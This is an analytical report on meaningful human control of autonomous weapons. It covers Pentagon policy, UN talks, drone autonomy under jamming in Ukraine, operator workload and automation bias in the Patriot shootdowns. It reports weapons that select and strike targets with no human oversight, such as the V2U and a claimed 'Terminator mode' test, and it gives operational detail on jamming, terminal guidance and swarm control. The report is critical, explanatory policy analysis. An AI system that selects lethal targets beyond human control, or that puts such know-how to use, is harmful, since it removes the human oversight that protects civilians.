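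The Turkish Kargu-2 is hard to classify because the facts of its use are disputed. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. The missing connection does not settle the question, because an operator can select a target before losing the link. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators chose the final targets on Russian airfields on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight and detonate even after losing the radio signal, which is semi-autonomous under the directive. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the same war take over control for the last 500 metres of the approach. Investigators cannot classify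 the Libyan strikes from the wreckage, because they would need to know when somebody selected the target.

Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the operator "in the loop". Just Security concludes that whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on whether people choose to let it act alone.

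The directive is stricter than that about weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, which it treats as autonomous for the purposes of senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously. An Altius with a working autonomous mode would therefore need review even if every unit ran it with human approval. It would not need review if it could act alone only after a software change that nobody currently intends. Field commanders are not allowed to make such a change on their own authority, but the need for review still depends heavily on the word "intended".

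The Pentagon's category of a "specific target group" is the hardest to apply. Its examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. "Any armoured vehicle" would presumably be too broad, though the policy does not state how narrowly an operator must define the group. Just Security tests the category with the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

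Tanks driving at 30 kilometres an hour can be ten kilometres away after 20 minutes, and a circle of that radius covers more than 300 square kilometres. Other tanks may be in that area, perhaps including one whose crew is trying to surrender. If the target group means the specific vehicles in the reconnaissance picture, the swarm has to recognise them again, and tanks of the same model look much alike. If it means any tank in the search area, the software is selecting the targets and the swarm is autonomous, regardless of how the brigade classifies it. The group may also no longer exist if the formation has broken up, in which case the operator's selection has lapsed and the drones should turn back or request new instructions.

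The rule about the commander's intentions favours turning back only if the commander meant the swarm to attack the tanks as a formation. A commander who meant it to attack those tanks wherever they went could argue that the swarm was still carrying out the order. According to Just Security, the hunt would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and it is unclear whether the commander would be held responsible for an unlawful strike. An updated directive could remove much of the doubt by requiring the order to state an area, an expiry time and what the swarm should do if the group disperses.

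### The software chain behind the weapon

All these classifications apply to the weapon itself. In a modern headquarters, however, one program may spot a vehicle in the video as a possible target, another may rank it against others, and a third may propose which drone to send. An officer approves the proposal, and the drone attacks the vehicle. The drone counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selected its target. But software did most of the selecting, and those programs are not weapons under the directive.

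Just Security warns that autonomy may not remain mainly in the weapon itself, and that individual weapons could become parts of a larger network of connected platforms. The American company Scale AI promotes what it calls agentic warfare, in which AI agents plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. It is unclear where such agents would fall under the Pentagon's definitions, although the Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it was building a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting, with human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out with the Pentagon in February over their use in fully autonomous weapons, and the scope of any limit on that use depends on whether planning software counts.

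Treating the whole chain as the system would match Ekelhof's account of how armed forces exercise control. It would also stop a manufacturer from moving the decisive step into a program that no weapons rule covers. But the chain has no obvious end. It could include satellites, maps and weather software, and if every update to any of them reopened the approval, testers would never finish. A workable boundary might cover only the software whose output determines which target a weapon receives and when, which would include the recommendation tool but not the weather software.

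### An attempt to measure control

Nayak and colleagues tried to quantify meaningful human control instead of describing it with adjectives. They score a system from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria, and the weighted sum is its level of control. They write about cyber weapons that choose their own targets, which the American directive excludes, but their criteria would suit a drone equally well.

| Criterion | Weight | Full marks if | Model system | Minimum |
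|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | The state has analysed the system's behaviour in all conditions of use | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Predict | 0.25 | The state can list the possible targets in advance | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Override | 0.30 | A designated operator can abort at any moment | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Time | 0.10 | Hours pass before a visible action becomes irreversible | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Audit | 0.10 | An outside body can review a log of every action | 0.95 | 0.85 |
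| Weighted total | 1.00 | | 0.91 | 0.875 |

The minimum score for human control comes from two rules of the law of armed conflict. Proportionality sets the minimum for override at 1 − 1/R, where R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. The authors choose 15 for R, which gives 0.93. Distinction sets the minimum for the other four criteria at π, the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian. The total needed is therefore 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R), or 0.875 when π is 0.85. It rises to 0.98 for hospitals and other wholly civilian targets, where π is 1.

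Eleven documented cyber operations scored between 0.19 and 0.66, far below the passing threshold. The model system in the table is an imaginary network-defence program with a legal review, logged actions and a kill switch. The paper includes it to show that a system could pass, and by the paper's own scores it does, with exactly the minimum score on predictability.

Nayak and colleagues then had three separate instances of a large language model score the same cases. The instances saw the written criteria and one-line summaries, but not the researchers' scores. They agreed closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement) and gave the model system 0.80 to 0.82, so it failed. They also scored the real operations lower than the researchers had, giving none more than 0.37. Nayak and colleagues accept the result and leave open whether any deployable system would pass.

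The raters are copies of one model and share the same tendencies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. The paper proposes a panel of human experts, which has not yet been convened. The experiment indicates that a written scale can identify operations with very little human control, but the scale cannot yet settle close cases, which are where a ministry would want to use it.

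The formula's central example describes a strike that the law already forbids, because an attacker who believes that an object is 85 per cent likely to be civilian should not attack it. The weights and the value of R are illustrative, and no court has adopted them. A high total can also hide a serious defect. A system with 0.60 on override and full marks on everything else reaches 0.88 and passes, which is why the method also requires a check of each line.

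That second check would matter for drones. A system whose abort command depends on a link that may be unavailable scores 0.5 for override, so its total is at most 0.85. When targets are very probably military, the required total is well below that (0.42 when π is 0.2), but the minimum for override is still 0.93. A drone that an enemy can jam therefore fails on this scale whatever it is attacking, whereas the American directive would let a commander decide.

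### The directive and the doctrine in 2026

A June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to review and update Directive 3000.09. No revised version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

Plans for using such weapons have moved faster. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November that requires guidance to the forces by 4 December and a first operating capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent's account of the memo, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, does not mention the directive.

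In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedure by which American forces decide what to fire at. It did not announce the change. The document is unclassified but unpublished, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg's reporters saw the new text. According to NDTV, a new chapter on the future describes a move from humans initiating actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

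In this report's terms, the chapter expects people to move from in the loop to on the loop, and possibly out of it. This is a forecast in a doctrine manual and does not approve any weapon. The chapter also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. Still, military planners use doctrine to decide what to train for and buy, and this forecast contradicts the idea that the United States is permanently committed to keeping a person in the loop. The 2023 directive would not prevent the shift, because its "appropriate levels" can fall as circumstances change.

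### Geneva and Shenzhen

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a text. According to a United Nations transcript of the chair's remarks to delegates, an expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026 after three years of work. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that legal compliance requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply.

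An earlier draft had specified what control would involve. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to keep two of that draft's measures: an assurance that only a human can change the system's targets and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the system. Measures like these are easier to verify than any of the three phrases, since a tester can try to make the software change its own target list.

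After Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, the final report also lost its references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. This was a serious loss for documentation, because a technical file records these properties. The US position is puzzling, since the country's own directive requires technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain. The United States may object less to the properties themselves than to having an obligation to other states to ensure them.

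No treaty currently specifies how much human control a weapon needs. The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. On 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over two more years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The experts will also recommend the instrument's legal form, and a binding protocol remains possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called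 for negotiations.

On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who had met in Shenzhen days earlier, had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, published in The Straits Times, quotes both versions.

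Under the broad version of the US-China agreement, a person would have a part in every decision to attack. The narrow version covers only the launch of major operations, so it would not apply to a single drone strike. A commander who sends a swarm after a tank formation is "involved" in the launch, even if the drones then choose their own targets for an hour. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement has some value as a political signal between the two main rivals in military AI, but as a standard of control it is looser than the American directive, which requires designers to build and test for human judgment.

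### Can anyone check a flexible standard?

No single level of human control suits every situation, as extreme cases show most clearly. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile cannot approve each shot, and requiring them to do so could get the ship sunk. The same rule would be too lenient for a weapon used over a crowded market, because one hurried approval could satisfy it. Just Security lists factors that a sensible judgment has to take into account, including the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail.

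Critics can reply that nobody can breach a standard that sets no level. An outsider who thinks a deployment reckless cannot point to a limit that the army exceeded, because "appropriate" does not set one, and the department that fields the weapon also decides what was appropriate. This is a fair criticism of the phrase, though "meaningful" and "context-appropriate" are no better. It applies less to the directive as a whole, because an inspector with access could check whether a weapon stays within its time and area, whether it breaks off when it should, and whether a trained operator can switch it off.

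The directive's policy section does not link the phrase to those tests by requiring a written record, before each kind of mission, of what level of judgment is appropriate and why. For the swarm, such a record might limit attacks to tanks inside a specified area until 14:40 and require the swarm to return if the formation disperses. A reviewer could later compare the record with the logs, which would be impossible if the commander decided what was appropriate only after the strike.

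The International Committee of the Red Cross instead wants states to settle part of the question in law, by prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricting the rest. A ban on targeting people would be comparatively easy to check, because a weapon's target profile shows whether it searches for people or objects. The ban would rule out autonomous anti-personnel drones even along a stretch of front where only soldiers are present, which military powers have so far refused to accept. It would also treat a drone that targets armoured vehicles as a weapon against objects, even though there are people inside them.

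## When there is no time or no link for a human to intervene

Speed, broken radio links and the number of weapons per operator limit what a person can do once a mission is under way, whichever standard of control a state has adopted. An operator with full authority to stop an attack may still be unable to do so because the weapon is two seconds from impact, out of contact, or one of twenty that need attention.

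### Fifty seconds for a missile, twelve for a drone

Suppose a ship's radar detects an anti-ship missile 15 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second. It will hit in 50 seconds. Assume that the ship's last defence, a rapid-firing gun, can hit the missile only within 2 kilometres and must destroy it at least 500 metres out, because debris from a closer hit could still strike the ship. The missile comes within range after 43 seconds, and the gun then has 5 seconds to destroy it. If the radar needs 5 seconds to confirm the track and the crew needs 20 to rule out a friendly aircraft, someone has 18 seconds to decide whether to fire before the missile comes within range.

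A trained officer can approve one shot in 18 seconds, but the margin is easily lost. If the missile comes round a headland and the radar first detects it at 6 kilometres, it reaches the gun's range in 13 seconds, before the crew has finished classifying it. A missile flying three times as fast, detected at the full 15 kilometres, reaches that range in 14 seconds.

Navies accepted decades ago that some weapons must fire without waiting for a human to approve each shot. Once its crew has put it in automatic mode, the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980, can find, track and fire at incoming missiles without further commands. The crew decides when to switch that mode on and can switch it off between attacks. Such guns have caused little controversy, although accidents have happened. During a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down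 an American aircraft that was towing the practice target. Both aviators ejected and survived.

An attack drone flying at 40 metres per second covers its last 500 metres in 12.5 seconds. If the operator needs 4 seconds to recognise a mistake and press abort, and the drone needs 1 second to pull away, the operator has to spot the mistake within the first 7.5 seconds, while the drone is still at least 200 metres from the target. The table applies the five abilities in Article 14 of the AI Act to both cases.

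| Ability | Ship's gun, 50 seconds | Drone, last 12.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Yes, with training and a clear display | Understanding survives; monitoring needs a video link |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Yes, but with little time to act on a doubt | Barely |
| Interpret the output | For one missile; doubtful for several | Only if the error is visible from a distance |
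| Disregard or override it | For about 18 seconds before firing | For about 7.5 seconds with a link; otherwise no |
| Stop the system | Yes, at the risk of losing the ship | Until about a second before impact with a link; otherwise no |

The drone's shortage of time is partly the army's choice. Nobody aboard the ship can slow the missile down, but the drone's operator could select the target from 2 kilometres away, which would leave 50 seconds, the same amount of time the ship has. The picture would be less clear, though, because a lorry at that distance may be only a few pixels wide.

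Air defence against drones can combine an early human decision with a fast machine. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 attack drones reach 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, about half the speed of the missile in the example. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes a Ukrainian interceptor whose operator selects the incoming drone with one click, and which then flies to the drone, recognises it and steers itself into it. The operator still decides what to attack, and pressing abort in the last seconds would seldom help anyone because the target is a drone carrying explosives.

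### Why jamming drives autonomy

A remotely piloted drone usually needs one radio link to receive commands and another to send back video. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and a receiver loses the signal when the noise is too strong relative to it. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the noise arrives 400 times as strong as the commands. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency can make up some of the difference. But an attacking drone flies away from its operator and towards the enemy's jammers, and as it descends, hills and buildings can also block the signal. Link loss, the break in communication between operator and system, is therefore most likely near the target, when the operator would most want to intervene.

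The command and video links can also fail separately, because the command receiver is on the drone and the video receiver is beside the operator. A jammer near the target may block the commands while the video still gets through, so the operator can see the attack but cannot call it off. Links can also fail without enemy interference. The Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses, communicates through Starlink satellites, and El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that a sharp turn or steep dive can break its connection.

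Estimates of how much jamming reduces the success of drone attacks vary widely. DroneXL (2026) cites a report in The Times that about 90 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, crash before reaching their targets because of jamming. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in a Ukrainian drone team in late 2024 and early 2025, wrote in War on the Rocks that 43 per cent of the team's sorties hit the intended target. The two figures cannot both describe the whole front, since a 90 per cent loss would cap the hit rate at 10 per cent. Jajcay's at least comes from an actual count, though of only one team. At either rate, an army has a strong reason to want drones that can finish an attack without a link.

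Some drones avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries commands and video without a radio signal. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), their share of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses rose from about a fifth to 70 per cent. The operator can watch and steer until impact, so a cable preserves human oversight better than any software. However, its weight reduces payload and endurance, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. A cable would not work for a Hornet, which can fly more than 200 kilometres.

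### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The most common response to jamming is terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone through the last part of its flight. The operator finds a target on the video and marks it. The software then follows it from frame to frame and adjusts the drone's course, even if the link fails. Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions.

Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that Ukraine began to use this technology on a large scale in FPV drones in 2025 and in longer-range drones in 2026. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites an unnamed defence source who said that by early September 2026 Ukrainian forces had fired more than 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia within three months, most with AI guidance. This claim comes from a single source,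 but the scale fits Axe's account.

Reliable hit rates are scarcer. The best-documented product is the TFL-1, a module that guides an FPV drone over the last 400 to 500 metres. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes it, and it costs under $100. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that all of its first ten test launches hit. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that a Ukrainian brigade had about 50 per cent success in its first 20 combat uses. Ten hits in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 27 to 73 per cent, so the result does not show that the module outperforms Jajcay's manually flown drones. A fair comparison would also require both to face equally heavy jamming.

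Another CSIS study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, gives the most optimistic figure. It estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The brigade's early results fall well short of that, although the technology has had more than a year to improve since.

The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a newer test that used the same conditions for every manufacturer. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on from at least 500 metres and finish the attack while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice. The pass mark was fairly low, since a module that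 hits half the time has an even chance of passing, but six passes out of seven would be unlikely if all the modules were that poor. The ministry also reports ten times as many successful AI-guided strikes as at the start of the year, though this increase could come from units launching more of these drones rather than from better accuracy.

A hit rate is of little use in judging oversight. A drone that follows its target perfectly will still hit the vehicle its operator marked, even if the crew has since got out to surrender or the vehicle has stopped beside a school bus. Simple trackers may also switch to the wrong target. CSIS describes how Russia's mass-produced Molniya drone locks onto a moving object that stands out from its background, without identifying it. If a civilian car crossed in front of an armoured vehicle, such a tracker could start to follow the car, and with the link down,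 nobody could correct it.

Ukrainian officers say people still choose the targets. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now works as an analyst for a drone regiment, says people remain significantly involved in every deployed system, especially in target selection. Ifri, a French research institute, reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 study. However, an expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes less human control. The operator guides the drone to an area and, if contact then fails, the drone searches for the target by itself. The expert warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

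### The V2U and Operation Spiderweb

Russia's V2U may already have gone beyond this. It is a small attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukraine's military intelligence published a technical description of it in June 2025, summarised in *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*. According to the description, the drone can search for and select targets itself, and presumably navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. An operator could also fly it over the mobile phone network.

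CSIS reports that V2U drones intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile modems, while those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. If that holds for the whole production run, the designers chose to remove the link. An operator could not stop a drone built this way, even without jamming.

The evidence for what the drone does on its own is weaker. The missing modem is physical evidence that nobody steers it, but a drone without a modem might fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch. Its powerful Nvidia processor and image-recognition software make it plausible that it selects its own targets, but Calibre Defence notes that it is unclear what the developers have trained it to engage. CSIS infers that the drones coordinate by recognising markings on one another's wings, but says it cannot confirm this.

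CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. It treats this as autonomous group behaviour, but V2Us captured in the following two months still had modems, so a remote pilot could have redirected at least some of the seven. Most of the technical evidence also comes from Ukraine, which is at war with the drone's maker. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) included the caveat "if these reports are true". The later captures have since strengthened the case, and CSIS's judgement that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system seems about right.

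Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian airfield attack, involved less independence. In a statement quoted by Janes, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that some drones lost their signal, continued along a preplanned route using AI, and detonated on reaching a designated target. Janes thinks that operators probably steered the drones by hand for the final approach. Both accounts can be true of different drones, and there is no public count of how many finished the attack without a link.

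Some of what the SBU calls AI may have been ordinary automation. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says that the drones navigated with ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists, which can follow a programmed route without recognising anything. It also cites reports that engineers used old Russian aircraft in museums as training data so that the drones would hit weak spots. A bomber parked on a military airfield is close to an ideal target for such software because it is large, stationary and unlikely to have civilians nearby.

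A Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 would be a far more serious case if the published account is accurate. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight after a switch to what the account calls "Terminator mode". The drone maker's representative, quoted by SOFX, said there was no video and "no connection to the drone at all", and that the drones would kill everything they saw in the area. No footage of the strikes exists, so investigators inferred the deaths of "a couple of soldiers" and the loss of a truck from what piloted drones found afterwards. The claim remains unconfirmed, and the manufacturer has a commercial interest in making it.

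### Twenty drones, two operators

Even with a perfect link and slow targets, one person can attend to only so many machines. Robotics researchers estimate the limit with a measure known as fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with the machine. The added 1 stands for the machine the operator is dealing with while the others run unattended.

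Suppose 20 drones patrol an area, each drone proposes one target every five minutes, and an operator needs 30 seconds to check each proposal. In each five-minute cycle, a drone needs the operator for 30 seconds and runs unattended for 270, so the fan-out (the number of drones one operator can handle) is 270 ÷ 30 + 1, or 10. Twenty drones therefore need two operators. Counting the work directly gives the same answer, since 20 checks take 600 seconds and each operator has 300 seconds per cycle.

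Those two operators would be busy every second of their shift. In practice, proposals come at irregular intervals, so a team with no slack falls behind after the first cluster and never catches up. The table shows what a standard queueing model predicts if proposals arrive at random and checking times vary around an average of 30 seconds.

| Operators | Share of time occupied | Average wait before a check starts |
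|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Grows steadily; about 120 unchecked proposals after an hour |
| 2 | 100% | Keeps growing, with no stable average |
| 3 | 67% | About 13 seconds |
| 4 | 50% | About 3 seconds |

With three operators, the wait and the check together take about 43 seconds on average. A vehicle driving at 50 kilometres an hour covers 600 metres in that time, so it may have moved from a quiet road into a village by the time the operator approves the strike. The wait is much longer if all 20 drones find the same convoy and send their proposals at once. Two operators would then need five minutes to clear them, and the last two proposals would wait four and a half minutes.

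An army short of staff can raise the fan-out without improving the drones. If operators spend 15 seconds on each proposal instead of 30, the fan-out rises to 20 and one person is enough on paper, regardless of how good such a quick check is. Letting the drones attack some kinds of target without approval also raises the fan-out, because it increases neglect time. The measure comes from a field in which less supervision usually counts as progress, so a high value in a weapons brochure may only mean that people check less.

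Russia reportedly also wants each operator to handle more drones. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a source in the Russian arms industry claimed that operators had combat-tested an AI system that lets one person switch between several FPV drones while the others cruise. The pilot can leave a cruising drone unattended, but could supervise two attacks only if the drones' last 12.5 seconds did not overlap. Air defence operators face the same problem when an enemy launches many drones together. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* argues that automatic interception lets an operator handle more targets, because the operator only has to select the target and authorise the engagement.

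### The limits of a stop button

A stop button lets people leave the machines running and step in only when something goes wrong. It helps when a drone circles for an hour with a working link, or when a ship's crew notices that its gun is tracking an airliner 10 kilometres away. It quickly becomes less useful when people have less time to react or lose the link.

An operator cannot stop a weapon if the signal cannot reach it. A jammed drone will not receive the command, and a V2U without a modem cannot receive one. More operators or a better-designed screen would not help in either case.

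In other cases the command arrives too late. A drone flying at 40 metres per second is one second from impact when it is 40 metres from a vehicle, and even if it switches off its motors then, it will probably still crash into the vehicle or close by. An operator who has lost the video, or who is checking a different drone, does not know that a civilian has walked into view and so has no reason to press the button. If one button controls a swarm of 20, an operator who sees one drone misbehave has to call off the other 19 as well, and may hesitate until it is too late.

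Stopping an autonomous weapon can also be dangerous. A crew that switches off its gun during a missile attack may lose the ship. An armed drone that aborts over a town and hovers until its battery is empty may fall on a street with its warhead intact. One that flies home can lead the enemy to the people who launched it. An enemy who learned to forge the stop command could disarm a whole fleet.

Designers can let a drone attack only while it keeps receiving permission, so that losing the link stops the attack automatically. This avoids the worst failure of an ordinary stop button, which cannot work without a link. Militaries object that any jammer would then protect whatever is near it, and that they bought autonomous drones to overcome jamming. This is a serious drawback, but it does not make the design unworkable. A commander could reasonably accept it for a drone that hunts vehicles among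 houses and reject it for a gun that defends a ship.

Whichever design an army chooses, the operator needs to know what the weapon will do when contact ends. In an annexed use case on human control, the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) recommends that the interface show what the weapon is likely to do after losing its connection: continue to the target, select a new one, hover or abort. These responses carry very different risks, and selecting a new target is the hardest to defend because no person has seen that target. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, an interviewee describes a drone that can decide for itself whether to return home or fly on through the jammed area until it recovers satellite navigation. Because a weapon cannot report its choice once the link is down, the operator can only guess what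 it has chosen unless someone fixed the response before take-off.

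## When human approval becomes a formality

An analyst can have a working link, enough time and full authority to refuse, and still approve nearly everything the software proposes. Formally, a human has made each decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that American policymakers have paid little attention to such software because they presume a human still decides. That presumption is safe only if the human catches the software's mistakes.

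### Why people approve what they should reject

Suppose the drone's recognition model, running at a headquarters, labels a civilian lorry as an armoured vehicle, and the analyst approves the strike. The analyst may have approved it for any of four reasons, which call for different remedies.

Human approval can become a formality through automation bias, when an analyst relies on the system's label even though the error is visible in the picture. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alert. It cites research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to study the next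 one, so a better model's remaining mistakes can be harder to catch.

Lost skill is a separate problem. After years of confirming labels, the analyst may no longer be able to tell the two vehicles apart, and would then miss the error even if they doubted the label and took time to check it.

A skilled and sceptical analyst can also lack independent information. If the screen shows only a blurred image and the model's label, the analyst would need a second source, such as a patrol report, to check the label. According to NDTV, some targeting experts hope that software could help, for example by checking proposed targets against Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review.

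Finally, a fast tempo can leave too little time for review. An analyst who could find an error in five minutes may have to move on after 30 seconds. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which human-led work finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system generates 50 a day. A single team checking those 50 one after another, round the clock, would have about 29 minutes for each. The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine expects AI to increase the tempo of operations and warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight.

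### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

All four causes appear in the official findings on the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Another Patriot unit later shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

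The Tornado's crew died because people accepted the first of these classifications. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Hawley's Army Research Laboratory report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), gives the decision time as less than 10 seconds. The British figure seems more reliable because it comes from an inquiry into the accident that had access to witness statements, while Hawley mentions the time in passing.

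The crew also had little independent information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself, but the Tornado's transponder was faulty and did not reply, which was consistent with the software's mistaken classification.

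An army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft "have atrophied". Hawley adds that army investigators criticised the training for its "rote drills".

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic". That suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 friendly flights. When real threats are this rare, a system can be right about almost every friendly aircraft and still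 be wrong nearly a fifth of the times it fires. A crew that knows only the one-in-20,000 figure will trust an alarm far too much.

Too many things went wrong at once in these incidents to separate the effect of automation bias from other causes. The British inquiry lists eight contributory factors, including airspace planning and classification criteria that were too broad for the threat from Iraq. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, US Central Command found that the operators in the F/A-18 case believed they were tracking a real hostile missile, and it disciplined nobody.

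Hawley's most important finding is about the years before the war, when operational tests showed that the software misclassified aircraft. The army assumed that operators would compensate but never tested whether they could. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, and the army revised the software. When it tested the new version with soldiers in 2006, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still, in Hawley's words, "all-too-frequent".

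### Experiments with civilians, cadets and soldiers

Experiments can separate the causes better than accident reports can. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they played ten rounds, each limited to 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was right.

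Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the rate was 20 per cent among people with the least AI background, peaked at 25 per cent among those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that knowing a little about AI makes people overconfident in it, and that learning more corrects this.

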